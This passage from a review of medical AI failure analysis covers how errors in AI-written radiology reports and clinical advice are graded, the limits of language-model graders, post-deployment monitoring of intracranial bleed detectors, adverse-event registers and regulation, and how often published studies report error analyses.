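To test whether a program can do this grading, researchers need reports in which radiologists have marked the errors. For an early collection, the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, six radiologists compared 200 chest X-ray reports with 50 reference reports, sorted the errors into six types and marked each as clinically significant or not. The project also produced RadCliQ, which combines several measures of overlap between two reports into a single number meant to match the radiologists' error counts. RadCliQ is of little use for failure analysis because it doesn't identify the errors in a report.

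Ostmeier and colleagues trained a small language model to write out the list. They had GPT-4 find the errors in 100,000 pairs of reports and used its answers as training examples. Their GREEN score is

matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors).

Kendall's tau was used to compare each score with the radiologists' total error counts. It is 1 if two graders rank all reports in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. RadCliQ reached 0.61 and the GREEN score was barely higher at 0.63. But simply counting the errors that the model listed gave 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists.

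A second experiment also supported listing errors. Two radiologists chose the better of two drafts for each X-ray in a series. Agreement with the radiologists was 23% when the researchers asked GPT-4 directly which draft was better, and 68% when they had it list the errors and calculated the score from its list. The small model was least reliable on errors of location. The GREEN score gives all significant errors the same weight, so missing the man's pneumothorax would lower the score no more than missing the fluid around his other lung.

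CT reports are longer and harder to grade. For a newer collection, MetricEval-BodyCT, Corbière and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the reports of 100 CT scans three times each and insert up to seven errors in each version, all meant to be significant. Two radiologists read each version without knowing what errors the model had inserted. The radiologists logged 1,582 errors in all but rated only 29% of them significant.

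The radiologists agreed fairly well on how many errors a report contained (tau 0.69) but much less on how many were significant (0.40). RadMatch, the researchers' automatic grader, reached 0.53 on all errors and 0.45 on significant ones. It matches radiologists on significance partly because they agree so little with one another, so investigators who publish harm grades should report how far their own clinicians agreed.

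### Invented findings in CT reports

Corbière and colleagues then used RadMatch to grade 13 models that write CT reports and 10 that write chest X-ray reports. As a baseline, they used a fixed text that describes everything as normal, so it misses every disease but includes no false findings of disease.

On one large set of chest X-rays, the best model made 2.08 significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for a fixed text that was identical for every scan. Most CT models did worse than the fixed text. In 38 of 41 tests, each of one CT model on one dataset, the model made significantly more errors than the text. The CT models found at most 38% of the significant findings and added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported ones per report.

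Merlin, a CT model, generated reports stating that the patient had had a hysterectomy for 86% of the scans whose reference report described a prostate. It was evidently repeating a phrase common in its training reports rather than describing the scan. The list of errors makes this problem plain, but a single score would have hidden it.

The grader counts a finding as absent if the reference report does not mention it, so some unsupported findings may be real ones that the radiologist left out. But on two of the datasets, even the most favourable model would match the fixed text only if between 43% and 69% of its unsupported claims were not counted as errors.

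### Severe errors in clinical advice

A general-purpose language model may be asked what to do for a patient as well as what a scan shows, and there is rarely a single correct text to compare its advice with. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) therefore listed possible actions in advance. They started from 100 real, de-identified cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians condensed these into 4,249 options, such as ordering a certain test or starting a certain drug.

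Three physicians rated every option from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means that the action does more harm than good, so recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings of 1 and 9 indicate severe harm, but an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. The ratings let a grader check for omissions, which leave no trace in the text.

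The current version of the study, with tests from mid-2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The literature-searching tools had the lowest rates.

Only 37% of cases called for a vital action, so an empty answer would have risked severe harm in just those cases. If four fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it left out a vital action in roughly 20 of every 100 cases, or more than half of the cases that called for one.

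One of the cases illustrates an error of commission. A woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug but wanted to continue taking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a cautious second infusion, with other drugs to dampen the reaction. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist.

The figure of 80% depends partly on the method. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. The method also doesn't count harmful recommendations that are not on the list, so errors of commission look rarer than they are.

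In the overall scores, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. The researchers chose this ratio because it kept the ranking of the models stable, not because clinicians judged the harm to be 24 times as great.

Other studies also found that omissions matter, but they differ on what share of errors omissions make up. *IatroBench* (2026) scored omissions and harmful advice separately for six models, and omissions scored worse in all six. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for harm by omission and 0.09 for harm by commission. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a study in 16 Kenyan clinics found harmful recommendations from a language model in 7.8% of visits. Unsuitable medication was the most common problem, at 46.2%, while missing a critical possible diagnosis made up 31.6%. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those cases, though follow-up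 found no resulting injuries. The Kenyan figures describe recommendations that reviewers judged harmful. Reviewers who start from what the model wrote will tend to find fewer omissions than reviewers who start from a list of what it should have written.

For open-ended diagnosis, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports milder results from 1,008 evaluations of the written reasoning of 17 models. Errors appeared in 8.8% of the evaluations, ranging from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. Of the 93 errors, 10 were of high severity and none was critical. The most common errors were stopping the search too soon and settling on a diagnosis too early, while invented facts were rare. These results concern flaws in reasoning, whereas NOHARM concerns the harm a patient would suffer from following the advice, so the two do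 not contradict each other.

The NOHARM results include GPT-5.5 but predate GPT-6 Astra. Wu and colleagues keep a public leaderboard for later models. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) applies a similar design to cancer patients and reports omissions and wrong statements separately for nine models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

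Eric Topol, a cardiologist, told Fortune (2026) that omissions need to come "as close to zero as possible". A model could achieve that by recommending every test, so investigators have to report unnecessary and harmful recommendations alongside omissions. Long lists also create a problem for the reader. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians work through some cases with GPT-5.4 and others without it. The physicians did better with the model, but often left out good recommendations it had given them.

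### Where automatic graders fail

Few hospitals could pay physicians to grade thousands of texts, so most of these studies use a second language model as the grader. This works well when the grader only has to match a text against a list. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to match answers to the listed actions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to check the matches. On 1,410 decisions that physicians had also made, the weighted kappa was 0.80 between the grader and physicians and 0.78 between physicians.

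Judging harm is harder for a grader than finding differences. Three radiologists checked 1,091 decisions that RadMatch made with the open model Gemma 4 31B. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 99.4% of the decisions that there was no error, but they downgraded 25 of 100 errors that RadMatch had rated significant. An investigator who used those ratings unchecked would overstate how dangerous the tested model is.

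Using a newer model as the grader does not solve this. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight models as graders, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with radiologists about as well as much smaller open models did. Only the smallest, MedGemma 1.5 4B, failed badly. Splitting the text into claims did not raise agreement by itself, since asking Gemma for the number of significant errors in one step worked about as well. The longer procedure is still useful because a radiologist can look up each error and overrule it.

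Language-model graders do worst when they have to decide for themselves what is missing. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), three language models judged whether a chatbot's answers to patients were complete. Their AUC against clinicians' verdicts ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, little better than guessing, with GPT-5 Mini scoring highest. If the models had been used to screen answers, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of them to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Even when a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that graders also miss omissions in AI-written clinical notes, though its main results come from a single family of graders and no independent clinicians labelled the omissions.

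Graders may also favour models from their own family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists this among several weaknesses, including inventing flaws and becoming stricter or more lenient after small changes in the instructions. In *IatroBench*, a version of Claude Opus did the main grading, and the model with the lowest score for harm by omission was also a Claude Opus. That result may be fair, and the study also gives scores from Gemini Flash, another company's model, for comparison. Wu and colleagues also compared graders from several companies and found that Claude and Gemini graders still ranked OpenAI's models highest.

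*AI Consilium* (2026) compares ratings from five language models with clinicians' ratings on eleven criteria. The best model reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and pooling the models' verdicts improved agreement only slightly. Investigators should therefore check a grader separately on each criterion, because one that agrees with clinicians about invented findings may still disagree with them about omissions.

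Such a check needs harmless differences as well as real errors. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) describes the ReEvalMed test set, which has 200 pairs of reports that differ by a significant error and 200 that differ in ways that do not matter. A grader that flags every difference as a significant error would get the first 200 right and the second 200 wrong. As with disputed labels, clinicians analysing their own hospital's failures should re-read both the errors the grader reported and a random sample of the texts in which it found none.

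## Finding errors once a model is in use

Every case in a test set has a reference diagnosis, but most hospital patients have only the report of the doctor who read the scan, and nobody seeks a second opinion without a reason. Doctors usually confirm a positive finding from the model before they treat it, but a negative answer gives them no reason to check further. The model's misses are therefore the errors least likely to be discovered. Statisticians call this problem partial verification.

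### Checking only the flagged cases

Suppose a hospital runs a detector for bleeding inside the skull on 10,000 head scans a year. It flags 600 of them, and radiologists confirm a bleed in 450. The positive predictive value is 450/600, or 75%. The sensitivity depends on how many bleeds are among the other 9,400 scans, which nobody has checked. Here are two possibilities:

| | 50 bleeds among unflagged scans | 450 bleeds among unflagged scans |
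|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Sensitivity | 450/500 = 90% | 450/900 = 50% |

Because bleeds are rare, the hospital can estimate specificity quite well from the flagged scans alone. But it cannot tell whether the detector finds nine in ten bleeds or half of them, since its records would look the same in both cases.

Counting only the misses that happen to surface can also be misleading, because it overstates sensitivity. If the detector caught 450 of 500 bleeds and 10 of the 50 patients it missed came back with worse symptoms, the hospital would calculate a sensitivity of 450/460, or 98%, when the true figure is 90%.

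A random sample of unflagged scans avoids this bias, but a small one gives only a rough estimate. If radiologists re-read 300 of the 9,400 and find two bleeds, the Wilson interval implies between 17 and 225 missed bleeds in the year, so sensitivity could be from 67% to 96%. A sample of this size is enough to rule out a sensitivity of 50%, but not to detect a fall from 90% to 80%.

### Where errors come to light

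The easiest check is to compare the model's answers with the radiologists' reports, since the hospital already has both. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found this approach fairly common. Ten of the participants did not monitor their AI at all, mainly because many of their projects were at an early stage.

Comparing a model's output with the radiologist's report has the same problem as using test labels: it misses errors that both make and counts the radiologist's errors against the model. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026) checked 495 head scans against a separate reference standard. Of the 197 scans with a bleed, the routine reports missed 16 and the AI system missed 8. The AI must therefore have flagged at least eight bleeds that the reports missed, and a hospital that treated the reports as correct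 would have recorded those eight as false alarms.

Reports also stop being an independent check once radiologists can see the model's answer. Investigators in Geneva avoided this in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* by sending the AI results to an archive that the readers could not open, but a hospital that wants its doctors to use the model cannot hide every result.

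A rise in agreement between radiologists and AI is hard to interpret. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study at two British hospital trusts, tracked how often the two agreed on chest X-rays. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose over three months at the other. The cases may have become easier, or the radiologists may have begun to follow the AI, in which case the rise would be a warning sign.

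If the model works alone, there is no radiologist's report to compare with its output. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) therefore suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal.

A later diagnosis can reveal disease that both the model and the radiologist missed, but the hospital learns of it only if the patient returns or another clinic reports it. Some patients recover without anyone learning of the error. A later diagnosis also doesn't always mean the model was wrong, because the disease may have developed after the scan.

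Following patients also helps investigators judge how much a miss mattered. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025) reports on 11 patients with head injuries whose bleeds the software had missed. Ten had a grade 1 bleed on a severity scale. The other had a grade 2 bleed and went home without surgery after four days of observation. Two of the 11 died in hospital, one of a later stroke and the other of a complication of COVID-19.

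User complaints can reveal errors that no statistic captures. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms it developed, most of which outline organs or process images rather than diagnose disease. Staff who notice an error submit a ticket, and the technical team looks for the cause. For three of the algorithms, the clinic also stores the outlines as corrected by specialists, which gives it a record of what the algorithm got wrong.

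Tickets depend on someone noticing a problem. At Mayo, weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, technologists had changed the description of a type of scan, and the routing software no longer recognised it. A review of misclassified cases would have missed this failure because the algorithm had produced no answers. Users may also not report errors they notice. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that doctors who find a tool unhelpful may simply ignore it.

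### Bleeding detectors in four hospitals

Ridley's *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?* describes a 2021 study by Voter, Yu and colleagues, an early failure mode analysis of a commercial product. They ran Aidoc's software on 3,605 consecutive emergency head scans at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It missed 27 of 349 bleeds and raised 74 false alarms, 77% of which came from harmless structures that look bright on a scan.

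Voter and colleagues then found that age, earlier brain surgery, and the type and number of bleeds were each associated with errors, even after adjustment for the other factors. They also measured image quality and texture, but found no systematic difference between the scans on which the software and the radiologist agreed and those on which they disagreed. The analysis thus identified patients in whom the software was less reliable, but did not explain why its sensitivity was lower than in earlier studies. Voter and colleagues warned that such "indeterminate failure modes" make it hard to predict how a tool will work elsewhere.

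They re-read only the disagreements, about 111 scans, and the AI was right in ten of them. The table compares their results with those of three studies from 2026:

| Hospital | Software | Scans | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Aidoc | 3,605 | 27 of 349 | 74 | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| Geneva | Aidoc | 2,153 | 53 of 331 | 101 | 84.0% | 94.4% |
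| Stockholm | Aidoc | 3,902 | 17 of 176 | 39 | 90.3% | 99.0% |
| Esbjerg, Denmark | RAPID ICH | 844 | 8 of 63 | 203 | 87.3% | 74.0% |

The Stockholm figures come from Järlevi and colleagues, and the Danish ones from *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026). Esbjerg was the only site where the software was part of the hospital's ordinary system, and the only one where experts re-read every scan without seeing the AI's answers. The other three sensitivities are more likely to be too high, because they leave out bleeds that both the AI and the radiologists missed. All four are below 94.5%, the pooled figure from 51 studies in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*.

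The missed cases share several features. In Geneva, 27 of the 53 were subdural bleeds, which collect between the brain and its outer membrane. Many of these were only 2–5 mm thick and lay along folds of the membrane. Older bleeds, which look darker on a scan, were also hard for the software to detect. It found 95.2% of cases with bleeding in several places but only 69.2% of those with bleeding in one place, partly because flagging any one of several bleeds counts as a success. In Esbjerg, the missed bleeds measured up to 6 mm.

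The false alarms in Esbjerg came mostly from thickened membrane (71 scans), calcium deposits in the tissue that produces brain fluid (58), and tumours or traces of surgery (24). The specificity reported when the FDA cleared this version of the software was 94.3%. At that rate, the 781 scans without a bleed would have produced about 45 false alarms instead of 203. Antulov and colleagues suggest that the patients' age contributed, since calcium deposits become more common with age. They also attribute the low positive predictive value of 21.3% partly to the rarity of bleeds. Rarity doesn't fully explain it, because the sensitivity and specificity reported to the FDA would have given a value of about 56% at the same prevalence.

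Products for the same task can fail in different ways, so a hospital cannot assume that one product's failure modes apply to another. Järlevi and colleagues tested two other detectors, whose makers asked to remain anonymous. For one, 85 of 110 false marks were on a large fold of membrane between the halves of the brain or on a nearby vein. The other made 98 false marks, and reviewers could find nothing to explain 17 of them.

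Sometimes a tool returns no result. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study in which the software could not process 5.5% of scans with bleeding. The review also reports that tools generally did worse in prospective studies than in retrospective ones.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

Järlevi and colleagues calculated that adding Aidoc to the first radiologist would raise sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0% without lowering specificity. The calculation assumes that the radiologist rejects every false alarm and never drops a correct finding because the AI disagrees. Experiments in which researchers deliberately show doctors wrong answers suggest these assumptions are too optimistic.

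*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected by wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

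*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how accurately people read X-rays before and after they saw the AI's answer. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals, who were also less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

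Doctors may still benefit from AI despite these results. Students gained 13.0 points when it was right, so if the averages held, they would benefit overall whenever it was right in more than about 42% of cases. The danger is greatest in a failure mode, where the model may be wrong about most patients of a certain kind. General training may not stop doctors from following wrong advice, since Sánchez also cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still did so.

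The size of the effect outside experiments is uncertain. Wrong suggestions are usually rarer in practice than in the mammography experiment, which could make doctors less watchful, but working with real patients may make them more careful. Antulov and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms may have the opposite effect by causing alert fatigue, in which doctors stop taking alarms seriously. In Esbjerg, almost four in five alarms were false.

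### Adverse event registers

Hospitals and manufacturers can report serious problems to a regulator such as the FDA, which publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices. Two types of product, one for identifying microbes and one for measuring blood sugar at home, accounted for 594 of them.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports in the database, covering only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. A lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe, because users report few of the problems they have with medical devices. A large number of reports is also hard to interpret, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device and some manufacturers may report problems more diligently than others.

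The reports often lack the information needed to find a cause. All 943 omitted the location of the event, 32% omitted its date, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting it was a health professional. These gaps matter a lot for AI devices because their performance can depend on where they are used and who uses them.

The recorded category can also be misleading. Both reports classified as deaths stated that the death was unrelated to the device. In another case, a patient received a negative result from a heart analysis and later needed urgent treatment. The report listed the event as an injury, but the manufacturer traced the false negative to a human analyst's mistake.

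In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. Of the 77 devices with at least one report or notice, 18 had a problem coded as "insufficient information", which gives a rough indication of how often the cause remains unknown. This figure counts devices, so it does not give the share of individual reports that allow a cause to be found.

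Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those had no matching entry in either register. Ren and colleagues matched entries by the names of devices and manufacturers, so they may have missed some matches. Still, a hospital that relied on these registers might have had no warning of about half the recalls.

Studies differ on the most common cause of recalls. In Ren and colleagues' study, problems with how people used the device were the most common, affecting 12 recalled devices. MedTech Dive describes another analysis, of 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, in which diagnostic or measurement errors were the leading cause.

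Better forms would not solve the whole problem, because some errors are visible only in groups of patients. If a model estimates an 80% chance of disease for one healthy patient, the estimate may still have been reasonable. But Babic and colleagues note that if it gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, the estimates are clearly faulty.

### What regulators require

The FDA's Medical Device Reporting regulation requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions. The FDA may therefore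 never hear about a bleed that the software missed but a radiologist caught in time.

The agency also published draft guidance specifically for AI devices in January 2025, as Healthcare Brew (2025) reports. The draft recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release, but FDA guidance is not legally binding.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation formally requires more than the American reporting rule. Manufacturers must collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. They must report serious incidents, as well as any statistically significant rise in less serious ones that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. They must also send users a field safety notice when they take corrective action for safety reasons. Reporting increases in incidents suits AI better than reporting single incidents, but it works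 only if someone detects them. Neither the American rule nor the European regulation requires hospitals to re-read a sample of the cases that a model classified as negative.

### What a hospital can do

The right response to an error depends on its cause. Liu and colleagues distinguish errors that come from the input or the user, which a hospital may be able to prevent, from errors intrinsic to the model, which only the developer can correct. When the Mayo algorithm stopped receiving scans, a problem that retraining would not have fixed, staff ran it on request until they had updated the routing rules.

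Lowering the threshold can catch misses that scored just below it, but hospitals often cannot see the scores. RAPID ICH gives only a yes-or-no result for a suspected bleed, so the hospital has to ask the manufacturer for a change or wait for a new version. A later version has a reported specificity of 100%, but Antulov and colleagues could not compare it with the earlier one on the same scans because the product does not allow both to run at once. A hospital that saves a set of scans with checked diagnoses can test each update before relying on it.

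Limiting a model's use makes sense when its errors cluster in patients whom staff can recognise beforehand. *Assessment of commercially available artificial intelligence software for differentiating hemorrhage from contrast* tested Aidoc on scans taken after stroke treatment, when dye from an earlier scan may still be in the brain and look like blood. The software flagged only 65.2% of the bleeds. A hospital could stop using the software on these scans, as long as the doctors know it has not checked them.

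Additional human review is more flexible but takes time. In Stockholm, a second radiologist reads every head scan within a few days. These second readers found 16 of the 24 bleeds that the first readers had missed, but the delay may be too long for a patient with a growing bleed. Reviewers should record their own opinion before they see the model's answer, because people readily follow a wrong one.

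Withdrawing a model is the last resort, and it is easier if the hospital has decided in advance what would justify it. Liu and colleagues recommend setting such limits for high-risk uses. The hospital in the invented example could re-read 300 unflagged scans a year and suspend the detector if five or more contain a bleed. If sensitivity is still 90%, this rule would suspend the detector needlessly in only about 2% of years. It would almost always detect a fall to 50%, but would detect a fall to 75% only about half the time. Detecting smaller declines takes a larger sample.

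Withdrawing a model also has drawbacks. Aidoc flagged 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist in Stockholm had missed, and a hospital that switched it off would lose that help. Doctors may also have become worse at working without AI. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may have caused the decline. The Mayo Clinic's decision to withdraw a model that outlines the prostate was easier because another model that did the same job was already in use.

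## How often published studies analyse their errors

A hospital considering a diagnostic model will often find little in the published studies about how the model fails. Researchers who checked papers against reporting guidelines have judged that anywhere from 7% to 77% of them met the requirement on errors, and much of that gap comes from differences in how the researchers counted.

### What the guidelines require

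The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM), a reporting guideline that lists what a paper on medical imaging AI should contain, appeared in March 2020 with 42 items. Item 37 calls for "failure analysis of incorrectly classified cases", according to *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak and colleagues, 2025). A 2024 update kept the original structure but expanded the list to 44 items, revised some of the wording and added an option to mark an item as not applicable.

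The CONSORT-AI guideline for reporting randomised trials of AI adds 14 items on AI to the general CONSORT checklist (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Item 19, in the section on harms, applies to any trial in which the AI can make "performance errors". Authors should report what their analysis of these errors found and how they detected the errors. If they neither planned nor did such an analysis, they should explain why. SPIRIT-AI, the companion guideline for trial protocols, has a similar item on plans for analysing errors.

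Item 19 exists because AI systems can make errors that are hard to foresee, and many hospitals may use the same system. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues therefore want authors to report cases of error, discuss their implications and describe ways to reduce the risk, so that readers know which patients the system is safe for. They also encourage authors to compare error rates between subgroups, but the item does not require this.

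Item 19 lets investigators choose which performance errors to count. The guideline defines a performance error as any instance in which the AI does not perform as expected, which can mean a small drop in accuracy, a wrong prediction or no output at all. A trial can also comply without examining any errors, as long as the investigators explain why. The share of trials that comply with item 19 is therefore not the same as the share that analyse their errors.

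Separate guidelines, STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI, cover studies of diagnostic accuracy and of prediction models outside trials. The reviews discussed below did not measure compliance with either.

### Imaging studies

Koçak and colleagues pooled earlier reviews of how well imaging papers followed the CLAIM checklist. Fifteen of the reviews gave results for each item, and together they covered 421 different studies published between 1997 and 2024. Item 37 calls for a failure analysis, and fewer than half of the studies it applied to reported one. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it, so authors omit failure analysis more often than most other items.

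Some of the 421 studies predate CLAIM and could not have followed it. Papers published after the checklist reported a larger share of the applicable items, but that share has not clearly improved since 2020. Some items, such as the reasons for the sample size, were reported noticeably more often in later years, but item 37 was not. CLAIM has apparently done little to make failure analysis more common.

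Readers usually cannot do the analysis themselves, because fewer than half of the studies reported other information they would need. This includes the flow of cases through the study, which shows how many patients the researchers excluded, and the demographic and clinical characteristics of the cases, which readers need to calculate error rates for subgroups.

The 421 studies come from topics that earlier reviewers chose, and only from reviews that published a completed checklist for every study, so they are not a random sample of imaging research. The share for the whole field could be somewhat higher or lower.

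### Randomised trials

*Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022) identified 41 trials published up to October 2021, and 38 of them (93%) included no analysis of performance errors. Trials should be the easiest place to find such an analysis, since investigators already follow patients and record harms. The three trials that included one tested software that adjusts insulin doses, an app for people with heart failure, and a model that estimates a child's skeletal age from X-rays. None of the 16 gastroenterology trials included one, although most of them tested software that looks for abnormal growths during an endoscopy.

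Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, reached a very different figure, rating 77% of 65 trials as meeting CONSORT-AI item 19. The trials were published in the two years after the guideline appeared in September 2020.

Later reviews of narrower fields give even lower figures. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) found that 2 of 19 trials met the item. The newest review, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), examined 74 reports of trials published up to April 2026. All but one concerned a language model, and 27 fully met the item. The paper also cites a review of ophthalmology trials that found no reported performance errors.

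| Review | What it covers | Met the item on errors | How the reviewers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koçak and colleagues | 421 imaging studies, 1997–2024 | Under 50% | Partial reporting was enough; studies to which the item did not apply left out |
| Plana and colleagues | 41 trials, to October 2021 | 3 (7%) | All 41 trials included |
| Martindale and colleagues | 65 trials, 2020–2022 | About 50 (77%) | Trials to which the item did not apply counted as meeting it |
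| Zhong and colleagues | 19 trials in primary care, to November 2024 | 2 (11%) | Yes or no for each trial |
| Ko and colleagues | 74 reports on generative AI, to April 2026 | 27 (36%) | Every part of the item had to be present |

### Why the figures for trials differ so much

The gap between 7% and 77% may exist because the trials date from different periods. Plana and colleagues note that most of their trials were already in print or under review when the CONSORT-AI guideline appeared. Martindale and colleagues excluded every paper submitted before then, so all of their trialists could in principle have read the guideline.

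However, the periods overlap, and 15 trials appear on both teams' lists. Plana's team found no error analysis in 13 of those 15. Martindale's team rated only about 15 of its 65 trials as failing the item. If those included the same 13, only about two of the 50 trials not on Plana's list failed, which is hard to believe. The two teams must have judged many of the same papers differently.

The main reason is probably that Martindale and colleagues counted a trial as meeting the item if the item did not apply to it. Their table combines these trials with those that reported on errors, and the result depends heavily on how many there were of each. If the item did not apply to 40 of the 65 trials, then 10 of the remaining 25 (40%) reported on errors. If it did not apply to 45, then 5 of the remaining 20 (25%) did. The 77% is therefore a poor guide to how many trials analysed their errors. In their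 discussion, they write that relatively few trials reported an error analysis and that the practice is still not standard, which is closer to Plana's conclusion than to their own table.

The 93% has the opposite weakness, because Plana and colleagues kept all 41 trials in the denominator, even one where it is hard to say what a performance error would be. That trial measured how premature babies responded to relaxing music. Leaving out a few such trials would not change the result much. If the item did not apply to ten of the 38 trials without an error analysis, the share with one would rise from 7% (3 of 41) to 10% (3 of 31).

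The 36% for generative AI is higher than the figures from Plana's and Zhong's teams, even though Ko and colleagues applied the strictest rule. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the 19 primary care trials (1% to 33%) overlaps the Wilson interval for Ko's figure (26% to 48%). Trialists may also be more alert to errors in language models, which are well known for producing false statements. Some of the 27 reports may have met the item by explaining why there was no analysis, which the reviewers' questions also allowed.

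### What a tick on a checklist can mean

Authors can present errors in very different depth, and a yes-or-no item does not distinguish between them. The table gives examples from earlier sections.

| What the paper contains | What readers can learn from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A confusion matrix | How many errors of each kind occurred | The lung scan study whose matrix shows ten missed cancers |
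| A few images of errors | That a certain kind of error can occur | The false alarms on head scans that the caption calls easy to dismiss |
| Causes counted over all errors | Which causes are common | The neck fracture study, which examined all 29 of its errors |
| Causes, error rates and consequences | Which patients are at risk, and what a hospital could do | The hip fracture audit in Adelaide |

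The wording of CLAIM's item 37 leaves unclear what is enough to count as a failure analysis. A strict reader might reject a confusion matrix because it only counts the misclassified cases, while a lenient one might accept a single printed image, even if the caption does not explain how the authors chose it. Koçak and colleagues also counted an item as reported if the original reviewers had rated it as partly reported. Some of the studies credited with a failure analysis may therefore contain very little analysis of their errors.

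Suppose 100 papers all print a confusion matrix. Of these, 40 also show images of errors, 15 count the causes, and 5 estimate which patients are at risk and how the errors would affect them. Depending on how they define error analysis, reviewers could correctly report that 100%, 40%, 15% or 5% of the papers analyse their errors. But a hospital needs the estimates of patient risk and effects, which only 5% of the papers would provide.

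Reviewers can narrow this range by splitting the item into separate questions. Ko and colleagues asked whether each report's authors had described how they identified errors, reported cases of error, discussed the implications and set out ways to reduce the risk. A report counted as having an analysis only if its authors had done all four. This standard is close to the last row of the table, although a report could meet it without giving an error rate for any group of patients.

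In *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Kale and colleagues (2024) plan a review of trials that uses a wider definition of error analysis. A trial meets it by including an exploratory look at the errors, a comparison of subgroups, or tests under deliberately difficult conditions. A trial that only compared accuracy in men and women would therefore qualify, even if nobody examined individual misclassified cases.

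They plan to go further than the other reviews by recording how often the AI erred in each trial, how serious any harm was, and whether a wrong output led to a wrong clinical decision. If software wrongly recommends a drug, for example, they will check whether the patient received it. Such a review could show how much the errors matter, which counting completed checklists cannot. The team screened 11,913 papers, selected 423 for full reading and planned to finish the analysis in July 2024, but does not seem to have published the results yet.

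### How far the ratings can be trusted

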